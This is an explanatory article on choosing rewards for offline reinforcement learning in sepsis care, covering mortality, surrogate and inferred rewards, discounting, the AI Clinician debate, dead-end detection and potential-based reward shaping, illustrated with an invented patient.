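# Choosing the reward for clinical reinforcement learning: mortality, surrogate outcomes or inferred clinician intent

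## What does a reward do when treatment is learned from hospital records?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions. After each decision, the algorithm receives a number called the reward, and it searches for the way of acting that maximizes the total reward. In games and robotics, it learns by trial and error. Medical researchers can't let a program try out drug doses on patients, so they mostly use offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of hospital records.

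Much of this research concerns sepsis in intensive care. Its best-known product is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of two treatments. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that the value of the program's choices was on average reliably higher than that of human clinicians. "Value" here means the expected total of a reward that people chose.

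### A patient with septic shock

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines septic shock as the subset of sepsis with the most severe disturbance of circulation and metabolism, and puts its hospital mortality above 40%. Clinicians recognise it by two signs that persist after the patient has received enough fluid: the patient needs a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, to keep mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average blood pressure over the heartbeat) at 65 mm Hg or more, and blood lactate stays above 2 mmol/L. Lactate builds up when tissues get too little oxygen, but also when cells burn sugar faster or the liver clears lactate slowly. Higher levels therefore predict higher mortality but don't identify a single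 cause.

The SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score grades organ damage by giving 0 to 4 points each to the lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys, so the worst possible total is 24. An updated version, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025, but the scores below use the older version.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend an initial MAP target of 65 mm Hg, or 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 and over, and norepinephrine as the first vasopressor. They also suggest giving at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid (a salt solution run into a vein to fill the circulation) per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. The panel rated the evidence for that volume as low-certainty, and it accepts either liberal or restrictive use of fluid in the hours afterwards. Researchers hope to use hospital records to fill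 this gap in the guidance.

An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg and has pneumonia, arrives with a MAP of 56 and a lactate of 4.6. Her SOFA score is 7, with two points each for her lungs and kidneys and one each for low platelets, drowsiness and low blood pressure. In the first four hours, her doctors give her 2,100 mL of fluid (30 mL/kg) and start norepinephrine at 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her MAP rises to 66 and her lactate falls to 3.9.

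But her SOFA score rises to 10. The table assigns one point for a MAP below 70 and four points for norepinephrine above 0.1, so the three extra points come entirely from the drug that raised her blood pressure. Singer and colleagues note that treatment can affect the circulation score, and they did not intend SOFA as a tool for managing patients.

Over the next sixteen hours she improves, and her doctors stop the norepinephrine. She leaves intensive care for an ordinary ward, where on day 23 she catches a second infection and dies of it.

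### States, actions and returns

The patient's record must be divided into time steps before an algorithm can learn from it. The convention is four-hour steps, which nearly all sepsis studies inherited from the AI Clinician, as Sun and Tang (2025) document in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. At each step the patient is in a *state*, a summary of her chart so far. Sun and Tang build theirs from 33 changing measurements and 5 fixed facts. The *action* is the treatment the doctors gave during the step. Sun and Tang sort fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which makes 25 possible actions. In her first four hours, the patient's fluid dose was in the top level (two litres or more) and her vasopressor dose was in the middle level (0.08 to 0.20). A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

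The 25 actions omit much of the detail of her treatment. Starting norepinephrine in the first hour counts as the same action as starting it in the third, provided the peak dose is the same. Antibiotics are not included, although they may have helped her pneumonia more than any of the treatments that are.

The *reward* is the number attached to each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the patient's course:

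$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The lower $\gamma$ is, the more the next few hours matter relative to the distant outcome. Researchers choose very different values. Sun and Tang learn policies with 0.99, while *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.7 to stress the immediate effects of treatment. Suppose a patient has five recorded steps and her death gives a reward of −100 at the last one. Discounted to the first step, that reward is −96 with a discount factor of 0.99 and −24 with 0.7.

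### How an algorithm learns from charts

Most of these algorithms work through *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect if the doctor takes that action now and follows a given policy from then on. Anyone who knew the Q-values of the best policy could simply pick the highest-scoring action in each state. The algorithm has to estimate them, and Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out the standard way to do so. It goes through the recorded steps one at a time and corrects its current estimate:

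$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ (alpha) sets how much of that gap to close. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the estimate for the patient's last step is +60, because most people in her condition survive. Her record ends there with a reward of −100 and no next state, so the estimate drops by a tenth of 160, to 44. On later passes, the lower estimate can affect the estimate for the step before it, and so on back to her arrival. Over thousands of patients, survival or death at the end of the record influences the values of the earliest decisions.

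This procedure is guaranteed to reach the right values only if every action appears in every state infinitely often. Hospital records fall far short of that, and the errors are worst where doctors all choose the same treatment. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that learned policies recommended minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Doctors treat almost all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment gets a low Q-value. Hardly any are left untreated, so there are no deaths to lower the Q-value of doing nothing. Sun and Tang guard against this by barring any action that clinicians would have been very unlikely to take in that state.

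### Whose policy the records contain

Hospitals don't record the *clinicians' policy*, so researchers must estimate it to apply such a bar or to compare a new policy with current practice. Sun and Tang estimate the probability of each action in a given state as the share of doctors who chose that action in the most similar recorded states.

The clinicians' policy estimated from hospital records combines the decisions of many doctors. Suppose that, among patients who looked like the invented one at hour four, half the doctors gave another litre of fluid and half gave almost none. The estimated policy would then choose each option with equal probability, even though no doctor on the ward chose at random. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) uses a simpler model in which physicians agree on one treatment and depart from it at random with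 some small probability. That seems hard to defend for sepsis, where practice varies widely and a doctor who departs from the usual dose often has a reason that isn't in the chart.

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records produced under one policy to estimate the return that a new policy would have earned. The common method, weighted importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. Every comparison between an algorithm and clinicians mentioned so far relies on such an estimate.

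### One chart, three scores

These methods use whatever reward they are given. The table applies one example of each of the three main kinds to the invented patient, without discounting. A *mortality reward* is given once, at the end. A *surrogate reward* is given at every step for changes in measurements that stand in for the outcome. An *inferred reward* is based on what clinicians seem to have been aiming for.

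| Hours | Fluid (mL) | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | MAP at end | Lactate at end | SOFA at end | Mortality reward | Surrogate reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | | | 56 | 4.6 | 7 | | | |
| 0–4 | 2,100 | 0.15 | 66 | 3.9 | 10 | 0 | +0.83 | +1 |
| 4–8 | 1,200 | 0.15 | 67 | 3.0 | 9 | 0 | +1.56 | −1 |
| 8–12 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 70 | 2.2 | 8 | 0 | +1.45 | −1 |
| 12–16 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 71 | 1.7 | 7 | 0 | +1.05 | −1 |
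| 16–20 | 250 | 0 | 72 | 1.4 | 4 | −100 | +0.96 | +1 |
| Total | | | | | | −100 | +5.85 | −1 |

The mortality reward, taken from the AI Clinician, is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The woman died on day 23, so her course scores −100. If she had escaped the second infection, her course would have scored +100 with the same doses shown in the table. *medR* (2026) notes more generally that robust patients may survive poor care and very sick patients may die despite the best care. Such luck should average out over enough patients, though how many are needed is a separate question.

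The surrogate column uses the constants in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which follow an older sepsis study. The reward changes by an eighth of a point for each SOFA point lost or gained, and by up to two points for a change in lactate. By this measure, her care went well in every four-hour period. Lactate accounts for 5.48 of the 5.85 points.

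A simpler surrogate gives a less stable assessment of her treatment, which can look good or bad depending on the discount factor alone. *TECM* (2025) rewards only the fall in SOFA from one step to the next, which yields −3 for the hours when norepinephrine began and then +1, +1, +1 and +3. These rewards add up to +3 without discounting but −0.75 with a discount factor of 0.7, because the early penalty for starting the drug then outweighs the later recovery.

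For the inferred column, suppose researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make observed behaviour close to optimal, to many charts from this hospital. They found that its doctors act as if each step that ends with a MAP between 65 and 75 earned one point, and each later step with a litre or more of fluid lost two. (The numbers are made up, but SCCM does advise against continuing fluid until lactate returns to normal.) The patient's doctors earned five points for keeping her MAP in range at every step but lost six for fluid. Her total is −1, and it would be the same if she had lived.

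Real inferred rewards are more elaborate. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranks clinicians' policies by quality, then fits a reward to the ranking. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns its reward from judgements of patients' clinical courses rather than from doctors' actions.

Published rewards often mix these kinds. The full reward formula behind the surrogate column also subtracts 15 points for a death, which would change the woman's score from +5.85 to −9.15. The weights in such mixtures matter. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examine a study of when to start the drug vasopressin, in which the reward subtracted 20 points for death and added one for each reduction in norepinephrine. They point out that such small rewards can add up over many steps and outweigh the penalty for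 death.

### What it means to beat clinicians

Training an algorithm on mortality would lower its estimate of the value of this woman's treatment, while training it on the surrogate outcome would raise that estimate. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn that an algorithm rewarded only for meeting blood pressure targets may cause long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor.

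What it means for a policy to outperform clinicians depends on the reward. Sun and Tang give a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death, and do not discount when they evaluate. Clinicians score 94.09 on that scale, in a cohort where 5.9% of patients died, so the score is in effect the survival rate. A policy scoring 95 would be expected to lose about one fewer patient in every hundred. In "Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models", the reward is the negative of the next SOFA score, and the learned policy scores −5.33 against the clinicians' −5.59. That difference is in simulated organ-failure points and does not measure mortality. Under an inferred reward, the claim is harder to interpret because, as Perera and colleagues observe, inverse reinforcement learning ordinarily assumes that the clinicians were already close to optimal.

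Which of these numbers, then, should a treatment policy maximise, and what has a policy shown when it scores higher than the doctors did?

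## What happens when survival is the only reward?

Survival is the simplest reward to choose. It matters more to most patients than any laboratory value, and researchers who reward it alone don't have to decide how to weigh a change in lactate against a death. Komorowski and colleagues used this reward to train the AI Clinician, and much of the later work on sepsis either copies their design or is a reaction against it.

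### The AI Clinician

The team used 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston teaching hospital, and 79,073 from a second database covering 128 intensive care units across the United States. For each admission they extracted 48 variables over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm assigned the patient's condition in each four-hour step to one of 750 states. The actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose, which later studies reused. Each patient's sequence ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not, and the discount factor was 0.99.

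Because there were so few states, the researchers could count how often each action led from one state to another and compute the best policy from those counts. They excluded actions that doctors had taken fewer than five times in a state. They built 500 versions from different clusterings and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on held-out Boston patients.

The chosen policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%. Its estimated value in that database was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

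That last finding is weaker than it sounds, since patients who are hard to treat tend to get unusual doses and also tend to die. The comparison also averages the dose gap over the stay, so a patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) point out this flaw themselves in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

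The public claims were bolder. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* said the system analysed the records of 96,000 patients, but the policy learned from 13,666 Boston admissions, and the rest were used to select and test it. The trade-press article *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. Such a figure can only be a comparison of estimated values, because nobody observed what would have happened under the other dose. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how intensive care clinicians take such advice, cites an estimate that models of this kind could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

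### The critique and the reply

Komorowski's team had scored a policy of never giving either drug alongside the AI and the clinicians. Three months after the results were published, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. They attributed this odd result to weighted importance sampling, which largely ignores patients whose doctors treated them differently from the policy being scored. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the clinicians' score but barely affects the AI's score if the AI recommended a different treatment.

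They also objected to the reward. Doctors give vasopressors to correct low blood pressure within minutes, but a reward given only for 90-day survival contains no direct information about blood pressure. To see what such a policy would do, they trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Its estimated value was 40, which corresponds to roughly 30% mortality, compared with the 40% of patients in the group who had died. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a fifteen-hour period.

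In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded part of the first point. They agreed that the zero-drug policy's score reflects only the healthiest patients, because only those patients went without drugs. They denied that the same bias explains the AI's score. A policy that gained from it would mostly recommend no treatment, they argued, and theirs recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This rules out that particular bias, but the patients who counted towards the AI's score may still have been atypical in other ways.

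Komorowski's team had a better answer to the criticism about low blood pressure. Jeter's team had used different patients and a different model, and the patient's doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests they had a reason that was not recorded in the data. Komorowski's team had chosen 90-day survival on purpose, because trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality. Gottesman and colleagues also observe that the ideal targets for sepsis treatment remain elusive. So ignoring a MAP of 60 is an error only if correcting it helps the patient, and with a mortality reward, the system has to learn from the data whether it does. Both teams agreed that the system was not ready to treat patients.

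### One outcome for twenty decisions

Dividing an outcome among the decisions that led to it is known as *credit assignment*. Riachi and colleagues note that all-or-nothing rewards make it harder and increase the amount of data needed. The AI Clinician's published code keeps up to 80 hours of each chart, not the 72 described in the paper, as Ji, Oberst and colleagues found in *Trajectory Inspection* (2020). That makes up to twenty steps with 25 options at each, or about 10²⁸ different courses of treatment. Whether the patient lived or died provides less than one bit of information, because most patients survive. With the 19% mortality of the Boston cohort, it provides about 0.7 bits per patient, or some 12,000 bits for the whole cohort. By comparison, the AI Clinician's table of Q-values has 18,750 entries (750 states times 25 actions), though many of those combinations never occur.

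The algorithm applies a patient's final outcome to every recorded step, without identifying which dose mattered. When the invented patient dies of her second infection, it penalizes all five of her steps, including the ones that saved her from the first. Such luck averages out only with enough other patients in the same states.

A standard calculation shows how many patients "enough" is, even under the ideal conditions of a randomised trial. Suppose one policy has a mortality of 30% and a better one 27%. The number of patients needed in each arm is

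$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.30\times0.70+0.27\times0.73\right]}{(0.30-0.27)^2} \approx 3{,}550$$

where 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. On the AI Clinician's scale the better policy is worth 6 points more per patient, while individual returns scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 92.

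Detecting the effect of a single decision takes far more patients than comparing two whole policies. If a three-point reduction in mortality came equally from twenty decisions, each would lower mortality by 0.15 points, and detecting one of those effects would take about 1.5 million patients per arm. This is a pessimistic case, because real effects are surely less even and an algorithm can pool information across states. But hospital records, unlike trials, are also biased by how doctors choose treatments. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and where the state doesn't capture how sick a patient is, adding more patients makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

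Ji and colleagues found an example of the noise when they rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code. In one state, patients had nearly normal measurements, and doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 mL and a moderate dose of vasopressor. Only six patients in that state had received this treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who got the common treatment, 148 (92%) survived. At that rate, six patients would all survive about 60% of the time by chance.

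The case was fairly typical. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where doctors had least often given the treatment that the AI Clinician's policy recommends. On average, doctors had given the recommended treatment 6.4 times per state and the usual treatment 154.5 times. The usual treatment involved no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87. At least some of the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors may therefore come from small samples.

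### What discounting does to a death

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth about 83 nineteen steps earlier, because 0.99¹⁹ is 0.826. Komorowski and colleagues chose this value so that late deaths would matter nearly as much as early ones. The remaining difference can still change a recommendation. One treatment might have 80% survival and a record of twenty steps, and another 76% survival and a record of five. If survival scores 100 and death −100, the first is worth 49.6 points at the outset and the second 50.0. The algorithm would pick the second, although four more patients in every hundred would die. For patients who are more likely to die than to live, discounting instead favours a longer course, which postpones the expected penalty.

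The discount also depends on the number of recorded steps, which don't always match the time of death. The invented patient died on day 23, but her record ended after five steps, when she left intensive care, so the penalty for her death is 96 points at the first step. If another patient died in intensive care at the twentieth step, weeks earlier than she did, the penalty would be only 83 points.

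All this makes the headline values hard to interpret. Without discounting, the clinicians' 56.9 and the AI's 84.5 would correspond to mortalities of 22% and 8%. With discounting, a course of fourteen steps, about the average in the Boston records, can return at most 88 points. On that basis, the clinicians' value implies a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16.4% hospital mortality in the test database, and the AI's value implies about 2%. These conversions are rough because stays vary in length, but it is hard to believe that different doses of fluid and vasopressor would save nearly nine in ten of the patients who now die.

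Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, proposes replacing the fixed discount with the patient's own chance of living through the next step:

$$Q_S(s,a) = \bigl(1-h(s,a)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{a'} Q_S(s',a')\Bigr]$$

Here $h(s,a)$ is the probability of dying within the step. $Q_S$ equals 1 once the patient leaves intensive care and 0 at death, so in between it is the probability of surviving the stay if all later treatment is the best available. Nanayakkara compared this with the usual terminal reward in 18,472 patients, 1,828 of whom died. Under the usual reward, states in the 24 hours before a death still had a median value above 0.75, on a scale where 1 is the best value the model gave to any state. The survival version separated dying patients from recovering ones far more clearly. But it needs a second model to estimate $h$, and Nanayakkara does not claim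 that the resulting policy is better than the clinicians'.

Researchers must also decide how to handle patients who are still in intensive care when the recorded window closes. The AI Clinician's code attaches the 90-day outcome at that point, as if the patient had gone straight from the last recorded step to survival or death. Ji and colleagues showed that a model trained this way predicts sudden discharges, even for patients in critical condition. In 52.8% of the simulated courses that ended in survival, the patient was still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% of real courses that ended in discharge and survival.

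### A benchmark where the return is the chance of survival

The easiest way to avoid these puzzles is not to discount. *ICU-Sepsis*, by Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, takes this approach. It turns the AI Clinician's design into a public simulator for testing algorithms, with 716 states and the usual 25 actions. The reward is 1 if a simulated patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, and the discount factor is 1, so a policy's average return is the share of patients who survive.

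The estimated clinicians' policy and random dosing both score 0.78 in the simulator, while the best possible policy scores 0.88. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the simulator only allows actions that doctors took more than 20 times in a given state, so even random choices are reasonable. The two scores may also match because much of what doctors know about a patient when they choose a dose is lost when the chart is reduced to one of 716 states.

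The limit of 20 matters a great deal. When Choudhary and colleagues lowered it to 5, as in the AI Clinician, the best policy scored 0.96, although only 77% of the real patients had survived. They suspect that the policy exploits rare treatments that happened to go well, as Ji's team found in the six lucky patients. The AI Clinician's score came from a different method and other hospitals' records, so it isn't necessarily inflated for the same reason.

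The benchmark also gives an idea of how much experience algorithms need to learn from a survival reward. Five standard algorithms needed between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients before their results stopped improving, even though they could try any treatment, which no hospital database allows. One of them finished at 0.79, barely above random dosing.

### Which deaths count

"Mortality" can mean death in intensive care, death at any time during the hospital stay, or death within 90 days. In the AI Clinician's Boston cohort, the number of deaths counted varies by a factor of more than two depending on the definition.

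| Endpoint | Deaths in the Boston cohort | Example of use | The invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 7.4% | Nanayakkara | Survives |
| Death in hospital | 11.3% | Komorowski and colleagues, testing on the second database | Dies |
| Death within 90 days | 18.9% | Komorowski and colleagues, training; Choudhary and colleagues | Dies |

About 60% of the patients who died within 90 days had left intensive care alive. An algorithm that rewards survival to discharge from intensive care would count all of them as successes. Nanayakkara excluded patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care, so the invented patient would not have been in the study.

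A longer horizon is closer to what patients want, but it includes more deaths that no dose of norepinephrine could have prevented, such as one from cancer two months later, and these add noise to an already weak signal. Hospital mortality falls between the shorter and longer horizons, but a hospital can lower it by sending dying patients elsewhere. The choice often depends on what the database records. The AI Clinician learned from 90-day survival, but its main test used hospital deaths because the second database recorded no later deaths. Of the three horizons, 90 days seems best for judging whether a policy helps patients. It is less clear which is best for learning from a few thousand charts, and nobody appears to have shown which yields the better policy.

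### What survival leaves out

The reward is +100 whether a patient goes home after four days or leaves after two months on a ventilator, unable to live alone again. It doesn't account for pain, delirium or permanent dialysis. Riachi and colleagues add that a binary reward can't reflect aims such as length of stay and cost, and Nanayakkara points out that survivors of sepsis often return to hospital and have a shorter life expectancy. *TECM* objects to an earlier method that labelled doctors' treatment good or bad solely by whether the patient lived.

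The reward can also conflict with what the patient wants. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment that is no longer helping, after which doctors aim for comfort. An algorithm trained on these records as if the doctors were still trying to save the patient will learn that stopping vasopressors is deadly. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours.

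This rule is a guess at what the doctors intended. It misses patients who never received a vasopressor and those whose doctors changed course later. Ji and colleagues describe a man who collapsed and was found to have pneumonia and a large lung tumour. Twelve days after his recorded window ended, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. His doses of fluid and vasopressor still carry the full −100 for his death. When Ji's team used the learned model to simulate his care from his first state, he was alive after 90 days in every simulation, with restrained use of fluid and vasopressors and no treatment for the cancer.

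### Using deaths to rule treatments out

Even if a survival reward can't reliably identify the best of 25 treatments, it might still identify some bad ones. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea. If patients who get a treatment in a given state usually die, that is enough to warn against it, even when the best treatment is unknown. The paper defines a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do.

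Their method learns two sets of Q-values from the same charts, both without discounting. In the first, $Q_D$, a death earns −1 and everything else 0. In the second, $Q_R$, a recovery earns +1 and everything else 0. For the best possible policy, $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the probability that the patient will die after treatment $a$ even if all later treatment is ideal. It equals 1 exactly when the treatment is certain to lead to death or a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues then prove that a policy is "secure" if it obeys

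$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses treatment $a$. If a treatment leads to death or a dead end 80% of the time, a secure policy chooses it at most 20% of the time.

They trained the method on Boston patients with sepsis and tested it on 2,942 others, 282 of whom died. Because estimates from limited data never reach exactly −1, they give a state a red flag when the median $Q_D$ across the 25 treatments falls below −0.25 and $Q_R$ meets a similar condition. Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged just over 12% of the treatments that dying patients received, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, and doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors at about the same time.

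Because most patients survive, even a low false-positive rate can make many of the warnings wrong. Forty-eight hours before death, the method judged 2.7% of the dying patients to be in a dead end, and it misjudged 0.2% of the survivors. Applied to the whole test group, those rates give about eight patients who died and five who lived. With that many survivors, the flag works better as a warning of high risk than as proof of a dead end, and its developers also suggest using it as a warning. A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), bases its warnings on the worst part of the range of possible outcomes instead of the average. It used data on 6,188 patients from a newer version of the Boston database, about 13.5% of whom died.

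It is harder to say whether the flagged treatments caused any deaths. Fatemi and colleagues argue that they may have, because survivors and non-survivors had similar SOFA scores and estimated values until shortly before the first flag. But patients who match on both can still differ in ways that only the doctor at the bedside could see.

The method is also affected by withdrawn treatment. Fatemi and colleagues count the last recorded point before an expected death as "death", including in cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop. Some dead ends in the data are therefore states in which doctors had concluded that the patient could not recover, and the charts can't show whether the doctors were right. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags alone to deny anyone treatment. If a hospital did so, the resulting deaths would enter its records, and the next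 algorithm trained on them would estimate even lower chances of survival from the same states.

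## How do lactate, blood pressure and organ-failure scores become rewards?

Doctors treating septic shock check blood pressure within minutes of a dose and lactate within hours, and adjust treatment without waiting 90 days to find out whether the dose was right. A surrogate reward gives an algorithm feedback on a similar timescale, so it no longer has to work out which of twenty decisions contributed to a death. However, researchers have to choose a weight for every measurement they include, and a formula can hide weights that few doctors would accept if they saw them written out.

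### A reward built from SOFA and lactate

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, wrote the formula behind the invented patient's surrogate column. They trained a neural network on 17,898 patients from the Boston database, with 48 measurements per step and the usual 25 actions. Their reward for moving from one step to the next is

$$r_t = -0.025\,\mathbb{1}\left[\text{SOFA}_{t+1}=\text{SOFA}_t>0\right] - 0.125\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t) - 2\tanh(\text{Lac}_{t+1}-\text{Lac}_t)$$

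The first term subtracts 0.025 when the SOFA score stays the same and is above zero. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Raghu and colleagues say that their reward penalises high SOFA scores, but this penalty is the same at a score of 2 as at 20. The second term adds 0.125 for each SOFA point lost and subtracts 0.125 for each point gained.

The third term does the same for lactate, but first passes the change through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. This barely alters small changes but limits large ones, so lactate can never add or subtract more than 2 points in a step. The team used tanh to keep the largest changes in lactate, which were far bigger than the average one, from outweighing everything else in the reward.

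The last step adds a reward of +15 if the patient survives or −15 if the patient dies. Raghu and colleagues chose the other constants so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh this final one. They base it on survival of the intensive care stay, although they name in-hospital mortality as their outcome of interest. The invented patient survived intensive care but died on the ward, so the total is +20.85 under their definition but would be −9.15 under in-hospital mortality.

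Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 7 during a step while lactate falls from 4 to 3. The SOFA term adds 0.125 to the reward, and the lactate term adds 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. The total reward for the step is about 1.65, with 92% of it coming from lactate.

### The hidden exchange rate

Under this reward, a one-unit fall in lactate counts as much as a fall of about 12 SOFA points (1.52 divided by 0.125), which is half the entire scale. Going from the worst possible SOFA score, with all six organ systems failing, to a perfect one would add 3 points to the reward, slightly less than two successive one-unit falls in lactate.

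Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the same ingredients and changed the constants. They studied 6,660 patients over the first 24 hours of sepsis, in two-hour steps. Their reward subtracts a full point for each SOFA point gained, keeps the factor of 2 on lactate, and ends with +25 or −25 for surviving or dying in intensive care. It also subtracts a tenth of the current SOFA score at every step, so it does charge for being very ill and not only for getting worse. (As printed, their lactate term subtracts a reading from itself and is always zero, which is presumably a misprint.)

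| | Raghu and colleagues | Wang, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of one SOFA point | 0.125 | 1, plus 0.1 for each later step that it lasts |
| Fall of one unit in lactate within a step | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| SOFA points per unit of lactate | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| Gap between survival and death | 30 | 50 |
| Extra risk of death that cancels a one-unit fall in lactate | 5.1 percentage points | 3.0 percentage points |

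The exchange rate dropped by a factor of eight between two papers that used the same two surrogates for the same disease. The gap is even wider if the lower SOFA score lasts, because of the extra tenth of a point per step. Both teams report trying several sets of constants, but neither gives a clinical reason for the ratio it chose.

The last row of the table is the most troubling. Ignoring discounting, an algorithm that maximised Raghu's total reward would choose a treatment that killed four more patients in every hundred if it lowered everyone's lactate by one extra unit within a step. Nobody on the team wanted that trade, but it follows from the constants.

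The choice of constants can also change the sign of the reward for a single decision. The invented patient's first four hours receive +0.83 under Raghu's constants but −2.49 under the 2022 constants. Under the 2022 constants, no fall in lactate could have offset the three SOFA points she gained, because the lactate term cannot exceed 2.

### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

If survival is the real goal and lactate is rewarded only to speed up learning, rewarding it should not change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the condition under which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and traces some well-known failures of hand-made rewards to not meeting it.

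Klassen (2016) describes one such failure in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the paper of the same name. Two researchers were training a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not punish it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal.

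The remedy is to attach a number $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, to every state, and to make each extra reward the change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. These additions, called potential-based shaping, do not change which policies are best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged in every problem, though one may do so in a particular problem.

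Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for courses that end, as hospital stays do. Take a course through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and add up the shaped rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of $\gamma$, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ can't affect the choice of policy, because the patient's condition on arrival is the same whatever the doctors do next. But treatment influences the patient's final state, so the final potential can affect that choice, and the guarantee therefore needs $\Phi(s_N)=0$ wherever a course stops.

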